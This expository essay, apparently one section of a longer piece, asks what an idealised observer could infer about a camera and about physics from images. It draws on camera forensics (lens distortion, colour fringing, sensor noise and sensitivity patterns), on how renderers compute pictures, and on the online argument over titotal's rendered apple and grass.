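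When Udrescu and Tegmark allowed the network only two numbers per frame, its map of positions got stuck with folds in it, like a crumpled towel. Allowing five numbers gave the map room to unfold. They then kept two combinations of the five, which accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

A second program then searched for short formulas for the acceleration. To put all five kinds of motion in one set of coordinates, Udrescu and Tegmark chose the origin and axes that made the formulas shortest overall. For instance, moving the origin can turn "acceleration = 2.236 − x" into "acceleration = −x". The program recovered the laws they had used to make the videos, apart from a small error in one constant. It also gave gravity a strength of 1 instead of 5, because it could use any unit of length.

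The network still recovered undistorted coordinates when the researchers warped the magnetic-field videos, as an unusual lens might. It also learned to ignore up to ten smaller rockets added at random to each frame.

This is much better evidence than the Cornell program that a machine can derive a law of motion from pixels. But the videos were simulated, each law took 3,000 to 5,000 frames, and the researchers built in the assumption that two frames are enough to predict the next. For gravity, the machine found a constant acceleration, which fits a planet's pull, an accelerating spaceship and a force from the ground equally well.

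## Traces of the camera in its own pictures

Udrescu and Tegmark simulated their videos, so no camera left traces in them. In a real camera, the lens, the sensor and the processing that produces the finished file each alter the picture and leave patterns called sensor traces. Forensic investigators use these traces to link a photograph to a camera or to find pasted-in parts. An observer that sees through a camera could use them to learn how the camera works, and some people have hoped that it could also learn what light is.

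### The lens

Lenses rarely follow the pinhole formula exactly. Many squeeze the outer parts of the picture inwards, so that a point at distance r from the centre lands at

r(1 − kr²)

where k is a small number and r is in units of half the picture's width. Suppose k is 0.05 and the picture is 2,000 pixels wide. A straight roofline 600 pixels above the centre then appears 589 pixels above it in the middle of the picture but only 559 near the sides, a bend of 30 pixels.

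In the 2022 argument, the participant who had proposed the patient alien expected an observer to work out the shape of the lens from such bends. A critic asked how the observer would know what shape the edges should have. In a photograph of a street, the observer has good reason to think they are straight, because a single value of k straightens hundreds of roofs, kerbs and window frames at once. Straight edges and one imperfect lens take much less description than hundreds of curved edges that all happen to bow away from the middle of the picture. The critic is right about titotal's field of grass, because the blades are curved even without lens distortion.

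With colour fringing, the observer doesn't need to know the true shape of anything, because it can compare one channel with another. Glass bends blue light more than red, so the picture in one channel comes out slightly larger than in another. Johnson and Farid (2006), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Chromatic Aberration*, described this as

x′ = α(x − x₀) + x₀

where x and x′ are the sideways positions of the same point in two channels, x₀ is the centre of the expansion and α is very close to 1. The same rule holds for height. If α is 1.001, an edge 1,500 pixels from the centre is 1.5 pixels out of line, which shows as a thin coloured border.

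Johnson and Farid's program tried many values of α and many centres, and kept the combination that gave the two channels the highest mutual information, a measure of how well the values in one predict those in the other. They measured its error as the average angle between the estimated and true directions of the shift. Random guessing would give about 90 degrees. On 2,000 artificial pictures of coloured discs, the error was 3.4 degrees. To find the true shifts for real photographs, they first photographed a board of evenly spaced holes through the same two lenses. On 205 uncompressed photographs of natural scenes, the error was 20.3 degrees. They blamed much of this on other lens faults that their model left out. Saving the photographs as JPEGs at a quality of 75 out of 100 raised the error to 28.9 degrees.

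To find forgeries, Johnson and Farid compared the direction of the color fringing in 300-by-300-pixel blocks with its direction across the whole picture. In genuine photographs the two differed by less than 60 degrees 98% of the time, so they treated larger differences as signs of tampering. *Accurate and Efficient Image Forgery Detection Using Lateral Chromatic Aberration* (2018) turned this comparison into a formal statistical test.

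An observer could use the centre of the colour fringing to estimate roughly where the lens's axis meets the picture. NAS3R and similar networks are built on the assumption that this point is the middle of the picture. The estimate is only rough because, in lenses with several pieces of glass, the fringing is often centred away from the middle, even when the picture is uncropped.

### The colour filter

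Most camera sensors have a mosaic of tiny colour filters, so each pixel measures only one colour. In the usual pattern, every square of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. The camera fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a pixel without a green measurement gets the average of the four green values around it. If those values are 100, 104, 98 and 102, the pixel's green value is 101.

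The camera therefore calculates two-thirds of the values in a colour picture. At eight bits per value, a one-megapixel picture takes up 24 million bits, but the sensor's one million measurements would take up only 8 million. An observer that found the rule for calculating the remaining values could save most of the other 16 million bits.

Most digital cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and calculate the other two from neighbouring pixels. In 2005, Alin Popescu and Hany Farid published a way to detect the pattern this leaves. Their program guesses a set of weights and calculates, for each pixel, the probability that a weighted sum of its neighbours produced its value. It then improves the weights, relying most on the pixels with the highest probabilities, and repeats both steps. In an untouched picture, the resulting map of probabilities alternates between high and low with a period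 of two pixels, which produces a sharp peak in its Fourier transform. Pasted areas often break the pattern. A simpler test uses the fact that an average always lies within the range of the values averaged, so the brightest and darkest pixels in a neighbourhood tend to be ones the sensor measured.

An observer could use either test without having heard of colour filters. Both tests work best when the camera used simple averaging, but most cameras use more elaborate methods that leave fainter patterns. Where the pattern is clear, it also answers part of a question that autocorrelation left open. The observer can identify the green channel, because the sensor measured green at twice as many pixels as red or blue, but still can't tell red from blue.

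### Reading the sensor row by row

Most webcams and phones read their sensors one row at a time from top to bottom, which is called a rolling shutter. Suppose a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,000 rows. A post that moves sideways at 1,000 pixels per second shifts 20 pixels between the first row and the last, so it seems to lean. An apple 40 pixels tall falling at the same speed looks only about 2% taller than it should, a difference of less than one pixel.

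The participant in the 2022 argument expected shutter effects to suggest that things move over time. These effects do record a short stretch of time in a single photograph, but a post that appears to lean might really be leaning. To attribute the lean to the shutter, the observer would need other evidence that the post was upright.

Flickering lamps provide a clearer signal. In countries with 50-hertz mains electricity, many lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second. Each cycle covers 500 rows of the picture, so a picture taken with a short exposure has faint horizontal bands. At 30 frames per second, these bands move up by 167 rows from one frame to the next. An observer that knew the lamp's rate could work out the time per row and then narrow down the time between frames, which must equal the time taken to read 167 rows plus some multiple of 500. Since the camera reads 1,000 rows per frame,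 it could be running at 43, 30 or 23 frames per second, or more slowly. The observer has to get the lamp's rate from somewhere else, as it does the strength of gravity.

### Counting light from its noise

The noise in a picture contains a different kind of information. Suppose an observer has a raw file, which records the sensor's measurements before any processing. Light frees electrons in each pixel, and the camera measures their total charge. If the electrons are freed randomly and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A pixel that collects 4,000 electrons on average then has a standard deviation of about 63 electrons.

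The camera multiplies the number of electrons by a gain g to get the recorded value. This multiplies the mean by g but the variance by g². If the camera records 4,000 electrons as 1,000 units, g is 0.25:

mean = 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000

variance = 0.25² × 4,000 = 250

variance ÷ mean = 0.25

The observer sees only the patch's mean of 1,000 and variance of 250. In a patch twice as bright, the mean is 2,000 and the variance 500, and in one half as bright, they are 500 and 125. Plotted as variance against mean, these points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.25. If each random event adds one countable thing, each thing adds a quarter of a unit to the recorded value, and the first patch received about 4,000 of them.

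Two complications are easy to handle. The camera's electronics add some noise even in the dark, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity. If these differences are typically 1%, they add a standard deviation of 10 units to a patch with a mean of 1,000, which raises its variance from 250 to 350. The observer can remove this extra variance by subtracting one frame of a still scene from another and halving the variance of the result. With a patch of 10,000 pixels, the estimate should be within about 1.4% of the true variance.

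This result is unusual because 4,000 has no unit, whereas the observer can't find an apple's width in metres or the time between frames in seconds without knowing something about the world. The straight line also suggests that light arrives in countable lumps, but doesn't prove it. Physicists can derive the same statistics by treating light as a continuous wave that frees electrons at random, so the lumps might come from the sensor.

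### What processing does to the noise

Observers rarely see raw pictures. Cameras usually apply a tone curve, which brightens the darker parts and compresses a wide range of raw values into 256 levels. The table applies a typical curve, 255 × (x/4,000)^(1/2.2), to three patches with the noise described above.

| Raw mean | Typical raw noise | Finished level | Typical finished noise |
|---|---|---|---|
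| 250 | 7.9 | 72 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 136 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 22.4 | 186 | 0.95 |

In the raw file, the noise almost triples from the darkest patch to the brightest. In the finished picture it falls slightly, so the straight line is gone. The observer could look for a curve that restores the line when reversed, but one exists for almost any noise that varies smoothly with brightness, so finding it would not be evidence that anything was countable.

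Other steps change the slope of variance against mean. To correct for the colour of the lighting, a camera might double its red values, which doubles their mean, quadruples their variance and raises the slope from 0.25 to 0.5. Averaging four measured green values to fill in a missing one cuts the variance to a quarter, so an observer that looked only at the filled-in pixels would conclude that the patch had received 16,000 countable things instead of 4,000. The alternation of noisy measured pixels and quieter filled-in ones gives the observer another way to find the filter pattern.

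JPEG compression can remove the noise altogether. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the noise is about one level and the step for a fine pattern is 10, the noise in a smooth patch is rounded to zero unless it gives that pattern a strength of more than 5, which happens less than once in a million blocks.

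JPEG leaves its own marks because it rounds each block separately, which tends to make brightness jump slightly at every eighth pixel. The strengths of the wave patterns also cluster at multiples of the rounding step, so the observer can work out its size. The observer learns about the camera's software from these marks, rather than about the light that entered the camera.

### Identifying a sensor

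The small differences in sensitivity that got in the way of counting electrons are useful for identifying a camera. Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan introduced this method at Binghamton University. It treats each picture as

Y = (1 + K)X + Θ

where X is the light that reached a pixel, Y is the recorded value, K is that pixel's fixed error in sensitivity and Θ is all other noise. A pixel with K = 0.01 reads 202 when it should read 200. As Fridrich points out, the pattern is therefore stronger in bright pictures than in dark ones.

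To estimate K, an investigator smooths each picture and subtracts the smoothed version from the original, which leaves a residue W containing noise and some fine detail. The estimate for each pixel is then

K ≈ ΣWY / ΣY²

where the sums run over all the pictures. Details of the scene change from one picture to the next and tend to cancel out, while the sensor's pattern stays the same.

The investigator then checks whether the residue of a new picture correlates with this pattern. Across a million pixels, unrelated noise typically produces correlations of only about 0.001, so even a correlation of 0.01 is about ten times what chance would typically produce. The usual score is the square of the correlation divided by the average squared correlation when the two patterns are shifted out of alignment. Here the score is 0.01² / 0.001² = 100, and investigators commonly count anything above 60 as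 a match.

In early tests, according to Binghamton University, Fridrich's laboratory correctly matched each of 2,700 pictures to one of nine cameras. A later test used more than a million pictures from 6,896 cameras. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) reports that a matching threshold of 60 detected 97.6% of true matches and gave a false match about once in 100,000 comparisons.

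An observer can average many pictures to separate its own traces from the world, since whatever stays the same while the scene changes probably belongs to the sensor. This is much harder with a fixed webcam, because the wall behind the apple stays the same too. A slightly darker spot on the wall affects the pixel values in the same way as a slightly less sensitive pixel. Dimming the lamp doesn't help, because both effects are proportional to the light. To tell them apart, the observer has to move the camera or wait for something to pass in front of the wall. The apple helps little because it covers only a few pixels.

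### Whether the pattern survives in phones

Modern phones combine several exposures, remove noise and sharpen details before they save a picture. This processing can weaken the sensor's pattern and can add patterns that many phones share. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues estimated a pattern from ordinary pictures taken with one Samsung Galaxy S10. Most pictures from S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ phones with Samsung's Exynos chips scored above 60 against this pattern, whichever phone had taken them. The phones' processing had added a diagonal pattern that repeated every 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other. Pictures from several mid-range models, including one released in 2025, contained shared patterns so strong that most scores were above 10,000.

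The sensor's own pattern was still present in the processed pictures. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues estimated it from the S10's raw files, which skip most of the processing, and correctly matched 94% of that phone's ordinary pictures with no false matches. The misses were pictures made by merging several exposures, because merging shifts parts of the frame by a few pixels. The mid-range models can't save raw files, so this solution doesn't work for them.

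Apple phones have a similar problem in portrait mode, which blurs the background artificially. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) describes a pattern that this mode adds to pictures and that produces stronger correlations than the sensor does.

The most recent test is more encouraging. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 pictures from 30 Google Pixel 10 Pros and Pro XLs, Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultras and Apple iPhone 17 Pro Maxes. They used 20 pictures from each phone to estimate its pattern and another 20 to test it, and compared phones only with others of the same model and software version. Pictures usually scored higher with the phone that took them than with other phones, but the two sets of scores overlapped in every group, most of all for the iPhones, so no fixed threshold worked well.

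Loison and colleagues then took a picture's score with one phone and subtracted its average score with the other phones in the same group. If a picture scores 300 with one phone and averages 250 with the others, the shared processing probably accounts for most of the 300, and the remaining 50 is better evidence about that phone. This improved the results substantially, especially for the iPhones, which suggests that the individual patterns survive. But some groups had as few as 40 comparisons between different phones, so the researchers judged the method at a false-match rate of 5%, which is far too high for a court.

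An observer with only one phone can't separate the sensor's pattern from the effects of the manufacturer's software, because it has no second phone's pattern to subtract. It could still include both in its bridge rule.

### Whether the traces reveal what light is

The participant in the 2022 argument expected the observer to learn about much more than the camera from these traces. From colour fringing, the observer would realise that the three channels measured the same kind of thing at different levels. From the channels and the small rainbows at edges, the observer would then work out that sunlight roughly fits the spectrum of a hot, glowing body. With a sensitive enough sensor, the observer might even detect the narrow bands of colour that hydrogen emits or absorbs, called spectral lines, which take quantum mechanics to explain.

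Edges in the red, green and blue channels line up after a slight change of size around a shared centre. The simplest explanation is that one set of optics handled three varieties of the same thing. Putting the varieties in order is harder. In a simple lens, green would fall between red and blue. But lens makers combine different kinds of glass to bring two colours together, and Johnson and Farid note that this often leaves a magenta or green halo. An observer with such a lens might conclude that red and blue were nearly the same and green was different.

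The fringing also reveals little about glass. In Johnson and Farid's simple model, α is the ratio of how strongly the glass bends two colours. For blue and green light in ordinary glass, α would differ from 1 by about 0.003 or 0.004. They measured differences of at most 0.0013, because the lens makers had cancelled most of the effect.

titotal objected to the second step on the same grounds as readers of *That Alien Message* had, that three channels can't determine a spectrum. titotal added that the observer doesn't know which frequencies the filters let through, or even that light has a frequency. The objection holds because describing a spectrum from 400 to 700 nanometres in steps of 10 takes 31 numbers and a pixel supplies only three, so a huge range of spectra would give the same colour. A hot body's spectrum is a special case because it depends only on temperature and overall brightness,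 so three readings could test it. But the observer would first need to know what the filters let through, and the camera has usually rescaled the channels already. titotal also pointed out that the observer wouldn't know what temperature was.

The rainbows at edges are too coarse to supply the missing spectral detail. The largest shift between two colour channels at the side of Johnson and Farid's photographs was about two pixels. If a lens spread the whole visible range over two pixels, each pixel would cover 150 nanometres. The red hydrogen line in sunlight, which is dark because the sun's outer layers absorb that colour, is only about 0.1 nanometres wide.

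Even good consumer cameras would miss such lines, mainly because a line would look exactly like slightly dimmer red light. Another commenter on titotal's essay argued that noise would hide the lines, but averaging pixels can reduce the noise enough. The hydrogen line removes roughly 0.4% of the light in a red channel 100 nanometres wide. A single pixel with 4,000 electrons varies by 1.6%, but averaging 10,000 pixels reduces that to 0.016%.

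An ordinary sensor can record the dark lines in sunlight only if something in front of it spreads the colours out, so a picture of an apple on a lawn is very unlikely to contain them. Hobbyists turn webcams into simple spectrometers by adding a slit and a piece of a DVD. The DVD's fine grooves separate the colours across hundreds of pixels, which makes the lines visible.

Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening, is a more promising clue. One of titotal's readers imagined an observer concluding that some unknown quantity is 1.35 times as large at the first channel's peak as at the third's. That is about the ratio of the wavelengths of red and blue light, and diffraction could in principle reveal it. Diffraction spreads the image of a distant lamp into a disc with a radius of 1.22 times the wavelength times the f-number. At f/16, the radius is about 12 micrometres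 for red light and 9 for blue, or 3 pixels and 2.2 pixels on a sensor with 4-micrometre pixels. At f/2, which is more typical of a webcam, both radii are less than half a pixel. The observer would also have to rule out a lens that focuses blue better than red.

Another reader sketched a route from the behaviour of light to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. An ordinary camera misses most of the evidence needed for that route. It doesn't record polarisation, the direction in which light's electric field vibrates, and it is far too slow to show that light takes time to travel. In the 20 microseconds between two rows of the rolling shutter, light travels six kilometres.

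## What rendered images keep and leave out

A program called a renderer computes an image from an explicit model of shapes, materials and lights, without using a lens or sensor. The image can look just like a photograph yet lack the noise, colour fringes and filter patterns of a real camera. titotal's apple and grass both came from renderers, so their value as evidence depends on which parts of the world a renderer copies.

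### How a renderer computes a picture

A ray tracer starts by finding the first surface along each line of sight. The harder part is working out how much light leaves that surface towards the camera, because the light may have bounced off several other surfaces first. Kajiya (1986), in *The Rendering Equation*, put the whole problem into one equation:

I(x, x′) = g(x, x′) [ε(x, x′) + ∫ ρ(x, x′, x″) I(x′, x″) dx″]

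In this equation, the light leaving a point is the light it emits plus the light it reflects from everywhere else. I(x, x′) is the light that travels from point x′ to point x. The term g is zero if something blocks the straight line between them, and otherwise 1/r², where r is the distance. ε is the light that x′ emits, as a lamp does. ρ is the share of the light reaching x′ from another point, x″, that scatters towards x, and the integral adds up these contributions from every surface in the scene.

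The unknown I appears on both sides of the equation because the table and the apple light each other. Kajiya expanded the solution into a series that adds light straight from the lamp, light that has bounced once, light that has bounced twice, and so on. In a closed room whose surfaces all reflect half the light that hits them, the bounces add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the direct light. Together they equal the direct light, so a renderer that ignored them would make the room half as bright as it should be.

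Exact solutions exist only for the simplest scenes, according to Physically Based Rendering's *Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm*, part of the textbook that documents a renderer named pbrt. Kajiya's own method, path tracing, estimates the answer by random sampling. For each pixel, the program works as follows:

1. It finds the surface point visible through the pixel and adds any light that the point emits.
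2. It picks a random direction from that point and follows it to the next surface.
3. It adds the light which that surface emits, reduced by the share that the first point reflects towards the camera.
4. It carries on from surface to surface, then averages the results of many such paths.

Suppose a pixel shows a spot on a lawn from which 30% of the sun's disc is visible past an apple. Of 100 random lines from the spot to the sun, about 30 miss the apple, so the spot receives about 30% of full sunlight. The renderer produces a penumbra of the right width without a rule for penumbras. With 100 lines, the typical error is 4.6 percentage points, which shows up as grain. Halving the grain takes four times as many lines.

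### Older and faster methods

Earlier renderers solved the same equation less completely. In what Kajiya called the Utah approximation, the program checked whether a surface was visible from the camera but not whether anything blocked the lamp's light from reaching it, so its pictures had shading but no cast shadows. Turner Whitted's 1980 method added shadows by tracing a ray from each surface point to each lamp, and it followed light off mirrors and through glass. Whitted's lamps were points, so the shadows had sharp edges, and the method ignored light from most other directions. An observer could locate the lamp in one of these pictures but would see no sign that a red wall tints the floor beside it. Cook's 1984 method used random sampling to add soft shadows, motion blur and depth of field, according to Physically Based Rendering's *Further Reading*.

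A game running at 60 frames per second has about 17 milliseconds to draw each picture, which is too little to trace thousands of light paths per pixel. Game engines usually project the corners of triangles onto the picture instead, fill in the pixels between them and keep the nearest triangle at each pixel. This gives exact perspective but no shadows or bounced light, so the engine needs separate tricks for those.

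A game can make shadows by drawing the scene once from the lamp's position and darkening whatever is hidden from there. It can light walls that never move by looking up bounced light that the developers calculated in advance. It can make a puddle's reflection by copying pixels from elsewhere in the frame, but this fails when the reflected object is out of view. Many newer games also trace some rays, but an observer might still notice a puddle that reflects only things already in the picture.

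### Which cues survive

| Cue | Path tracer | Game engine |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, and near objects hiding far ones | Exact | Exact |
| Cast shadows and penumbras | Correct for the chosen lights | Approximate |
| Light bouncing between surfaces | Correct, with some grain | Often precomputed or faked |
| Blur from focus and movement | Optional | Usually imitated afterwards |
| Lens distortion and colour fringes | Usually missing | Missing, or added for effect |
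| Photon noise, filter mosaic, rolling shutter | Usually missing | Usually missing |
| Diffraction and polarisation | Usually missing | Missing |
| Full spectrum of the light | Sometimes computed | Rarely computed |
| Background clutter | Whatever the artist adds | Whatever the artist adds |
| Motion caused by forces | Needs an animator or a separate program | Often a simplified physics program |

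Renderers do well on the cues near the top because these depend on light travelling in straight lines. The wave behaviour of light matters mostly at scales of a few hundred nanometres, and simulating waves is impractical for anything larger than a few micrometres. Physically Based Rendering therefore relies mostly on equations from the sixteenth to the early nineteenth century.

Renderers leave out the most detail when they model the camera. Physically Based Rendering's *Film and Imaging* describes pbrt's sensor, which converts light to red, green and blue using response curves from real cameras. The sensor has no photon noise or mosaic of colour filters, and it doesn't read the picture row by row. Doubling a real camera's gain to brighten a dim scene also doubles the noise in its readings, but raising the gain in pbrt adds no sensor noise. In a real camera, light that reaches the sensor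 at an angle also makes a dimmer image. At 20 degrees from the lens's axis, brightness falls to cos⁴ 20°, or 78% of its value on the axis. pbrt applies this rule only in its most detailed camera model, because most other renderers ignore it.

An observer could distinguish path-tracing grain from photon noise, which it may resemble at first, by measuring how the variance changes with brightness. If two patches of paper are under the same light and one reflects twice as much as the other, the lighter patch has twice the variance with photon noise but four times the variance with path tracing, because every path's contribution doubles. Most artists smooth the grain away, and the test doesn't work on those images.

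Physically Based Rendering's *Radiometry* names diffraction and interference as the most significant losses from treating light as rays. In an image rendered this way, a distant lamp doesn't spread into a disc whose width depends on wavelength, so higher resolution wouldn't help an observer compare the wavelengths of red and blue. In the 2022 argument, the participant who proposed the patient alien expected a superintelligence to learn much more from a photograph of an apple than from a ray-traced video of one. But ordinary cameras rarely record diffraction or spectral lines either, so for those the practical difference is small.

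Some renders even follow a physical law that nothing in their simulated world causes. Physically Based Rendering reports that artists' software commonly gives lamps the spectrum of a hot, glowing body. Physicists needed quantum theory to explain that spectrum, but a programmer can reproduce it from the formula without simulating what causes it.

### What titotal's apple still reveals

The commenter who inferred a distant light from titotal's apple pointed to the shadows, water drops that bent the light, and dents whose bright and dark sides were reversed. They also inferred that fainter light came from the whole upper half of the surroundings.

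These are sensible inferences about a virtual scene. Kajiya's equation includes a huge hemisphere around the scene, which can act as a sky, and artists who want sunlight often choose a lamp whose rays are all parallel. But the commenter can't also infer that the light is very large, because a program can define a virtual sun by only its direction and angular width, without a distance or a size in metres.

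The drops might contain some real physics. Light entering water at 45 degrees to the perpendicular continues at 32 degrees, and a ray tracer reproduces this if the artist enters water's refractive index, 1.33. An observer could in principle recover that number from how a drop distorts the skin beneath it. It couldn't learn why water forms drops, because an artist can place them by hand and the program can render them without simulating the forces that hold them together or pull them down the skin. Another commenter thought the drops might show interesting refraction or diffraction, but noted that they covered few pixels and so might not hold enough information.

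### Empty settings, missing traces and missing causes

A picture can lack information because its setting is empty. Without a lawn beneath it, an apple casts no visible shadow, and without other objects, an observer has nothing to compare it with. Titotal's two pictures were criticized for having so little background detail, but that criticism applies to those pictures more than to rendering. A photograph of an apple against black velvet has just as little background detail, and an artist can put a rendered apple in a cluttered kitchen.

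A rendered image may also lack sensor traces. An observer then learns less about the camera's hardware, though it can still work out the virtual camera's position and focal length. Anyone can add these traces to a finished picture without changing the model of the scene.

The most serious gap is in the physical causes of an object's appearance. A real apple is red because pigments in its skin absorb other colours, whereas a rendered one can be red because a file contains the numbers 190, 30 and 40. Real grass bends under its own weight, but an artist may have drawn a rendered blade already bent. The rendered apple may not have an inside, since Kajiya's equation needs only surfaces. An observer could measure the apple's colour, the grass's bend and an object's fall perfectly, and there would still be no pigment, stiffness or planet causing them. Adding noise afterwards would not supply these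 causes, because someone would have to simulate them first.

### Telling photographs from computer graphics

Lyu and Farid (2005), in *How Realistic is Photorealistic?*, tested whether software could tell photographs from realistic renders. They collected 40,000 photographs and 6,000 renders from websites and took the central 256 by 256 pixels of each. They split each square into details of different sizes and directions, then calculated 216 numbers describing how strong these details were and how well neighbouring details predicted each other. They trained a classifier on four-fifths of the images and tested it on the rest.

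Averaged over 100 random splits, the best classifier correctly identified about 67% of the renders and misclassified about 1% of the photographs. Photographs of trees and plants were especially easy to classify, and the renders it identified most easily tended to look plastic or lack fine detail. The photographs it misclassified included several road signs and one painting.

A flag is stronger evidence that a picture is a render than a pass is that it is a photograph. With 66.8% of renders and 1.2% of photographs flagged, a render is about 56 times as likely as a photograph to be flagged, but a photograph is only about three times as likely as a render to pass. If half of all pictures were renders, a flagged picture would have a 98% chance of being a render, and a picture that passed would still have a 25% chance.

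Ng, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *Physics-Motivated Features for Distinguishing Photographic Images and Computer Graphics*, looked for physical reasons for the difference. They identified three:

- **Shape.** Artists approximate curved surfaces with flat polygons, which can leave unusually sharp edges and corners. Rough natural surfaces are especially hard to model this way.
- **Reflection.** Renderers often treat the three colour channels as independent, which isn't true of most real materials. Looking through 100 renders and 100 photographs, the researchers saw signs of this in about 20% of the renders and fewer than 5% of the photographs.
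- **Tone.** Some renders skip the tone curve that cameras apply.

The last difference is easy to check with the tone curve 255 × (x/4,000)^(1/2.2). A raw step from 100 to 140 becomes a step of about 8 levels in the finished picture, while a step from 3,000 to 3,040 becomes about 1.4. Without the curve, both would be about 2.5 levels. Faint edges are therefore stronger in the dark parts of a photograph and weaker in the bright parts than in an uncorrected render.

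Ng and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,600 photographs and 800 renders. It was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 80.3% for Lyu and Farid's measurements and about 67% for calling everything a photograph. It did worst on rendered nature scenes when it had been trained without any, classifying only 49% of 181 correctly. titotal's field of grass is a scene of this kind.

They then displayed all 800 renders on a monitor in a dark room and photographed the screen. The classifier accepted 96.6% of the new pictures as photographs. This was right in one of the two senses that Ng and colleagues distinguish, since the pictures came from a camera, but they did not show a real physical scene. Adding photographs of the screen to the training set as examples of computer graphics made the trick ineffective, but this defense required knowing about the trick in advance.

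These percentages describe graphics from about 2005 and are a poor guide to pictures made today. Renderers have improved and phones now process photographs heavily, so rendered images and photographs have become more alike.

### Adding a camera's faults

The missing traces can affect software that learns from renders. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find cars in rendered street scenes and tested them on 1,480 real photographs from KITTI, a collection taken from a moving car. They trained some networks on the original renders alone and others on the originals plus copies altered with random amounts of colour fringing, blur, over- or under-exposure, sensor noise and colour shift.

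The table gives the networks' scores out of 100 for finding cars, starting from 2,975 training pictures each time.

| Source of training pictures | Originals only | With camera effects |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, a rendered imitation of KITTI | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| The game *Grand Theft Auto* | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Cityscapes, real photographs of other streets | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| KITTI itself | 79.1 | 81.9 |

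With camera effects added, Virtual KITTI pictures were nearly as useful as real photographs of other streets. The altered pictures also did better than the full set of about 21,000 unaltered ones, which scored 58.3, even though the full set was more than seven times as large. The improvement was clearest for small, distant cars, where a few pixels of blur or fringing make a big difference.

Colour fringing alone raised the Virtual KITTI score to 61.1, nearly as high as all five effects together. For the game, blur helped most. Adding the effects to real photographs also raised the score by two or three points, although the photographs already had a camera's faults, so part of the benefit probably came from more varied training. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because rotating, scaling and cropping the full Virtual KITTI set lowered its score by 3.1 points, and adding plain random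 noise lowered it by 1.3. Carlson and colleagues also chose the strengths of the effects partly by which settings scored best, which may have inflated the results.

Their sensor noise was more realistic. It grew with brightness, as photon noise does, and followed the mosaic of colour filters and the averaging that fills in missing colours. A render with this noise could contain the filter pattern that forensic investigators look for.

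Recent simulations go further. Koren (2026), in *Image Sensor Noise Model for Image System Simulation*, measures a real sensor's noise from raw pictures of a test chart, for use in a simulation that also includes the lens and the camera's processing. If V is the recorded brightness, Koren's formula for the typical noise has the form

√(a² + b²V + c²V²)

where a is the noise in the dark, b sets the photon noise, and c reflects the small differences in sensitivity between pixels. If a is 2, b² is 0.25 and c is 0.01, a patch with a brightness of 1,000 gets typical noise of about 19 units. Lyu (2022), in *Validation of Physics-Based Image Systems Simulation With 3-D Scenes*, a different Lyu, checked a simulated camera against a real one by photographing a specially built box and comparing measurements from the real and simulated pictures.

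A missing trace is therefore more informative than a present one. A raw photograph with no noise would be very strange, so a noiseless raw file is good evidence of rendering. A noiseless finished picture is weaker evidence, since JPEG compression and a phone's processing can remove noise from real photographs. Noise that fits the formula is even weaker evidence that a camera took the picture, because a short program can add it.

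Even a camera's individual pattern can't prove that an image is a photograph rather than a render. Someone who has estimated a phone's sensitivity pattern, K, from its photographs can multiply a render by 1 + K, and the result will match that phone. The observer's best hope is that the forger has made a mistake, such as simulating lens and sensor faults that no single camera would have together.

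### Arguments about simulated worlds

titotal drew a broader conclusion from the two renders. If an AI's whole world is a simulation, titotal argued, Ockham's razor becomes much stronger. General relativity would be a waste of effort in a simulation of one falling apple, so the builders would include only the simplest laws that did the job.

A commenter objected that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples or grass, which depend on organic chemistry, nuclear reactions and much else. The commenter concluded that an observer looking for the simplest laws that can produce life would favour quantum mechanics and general relativity. titotal replied that the apple and grass in the pictures had needed none of this, and asked why a clump of red things needs nuclear reactions to stick together. That is a good answer for a picture, because the commenter's argument works only if the observer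 already has reason to think the red surface belongs to a living thing.

Another commenter thought that the programs behind the pictures were much more complicated than physics. This is plausible if complexity is measured by description length. If a model apple has 10,000 corners, each with three 16-bit coordinates, its shape takes 480,000 bits, about sixty times the kilobyte that one commenter had allowed for general relativity. But the laws of physics would also need a bridge rule to produce the picture, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

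titotal's version of the razor is really about the builders' effort, which can favour a different program from description length. Kajiya's equation fits on one line but takes an enormous number of paths to compute. Game engines run faster because they use separate tricks for shadows, reflections and bounced light, and those tricks take much longer to write down. The commenter who had inferred the distant light made a related point, arguing that limits on the simulators' computing power weaken the razor instead of strengthening it. This is a persuasive reply to titotal. Builders who are short of computing power will choose laws that are cheap to run, and such laws need not be short to state.

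The same commenter pointed out that whoever modeled the apple and the grass had presumably seen real ones, so a render is indirect evidence about the artist's world. How much evidence depends on what the artist copied. If an animator traced a real fall frame by frame, the animated apple would accelerate as the real one did under Earth's gravity, and an observer could measure that acceleration about as well as from the original film. If the animator placed the apple by eye, the measured acceleration would depend on the animator's taste.

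Another commenter argued that someone's decision to make a picture and show it to the observer is also evidence, since any theory of the world has to allow for it. The commenter thought it possible in principle, but unlikely, that an observer could infer general relativity from a rendered apple by considering which universes contain intelligent beings who would make such a picture. The main difficulty is that beings living under many different physical laws might draw round red fruit. The picture would therefore provide little evidence for choosing between those laws, and the choice would depend almost entirely on the observer's prior.

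A reader of titotal's post on Substack raised what they called "art theories", in which the frames come from an animation that obeys no physics. An artist can draw an apple that speeds up, floats or stops in mid-air. If a long animation kept to one constant acceleration, an observer would have good reason to suspect a rule behind it, but three frames are too few to show this.

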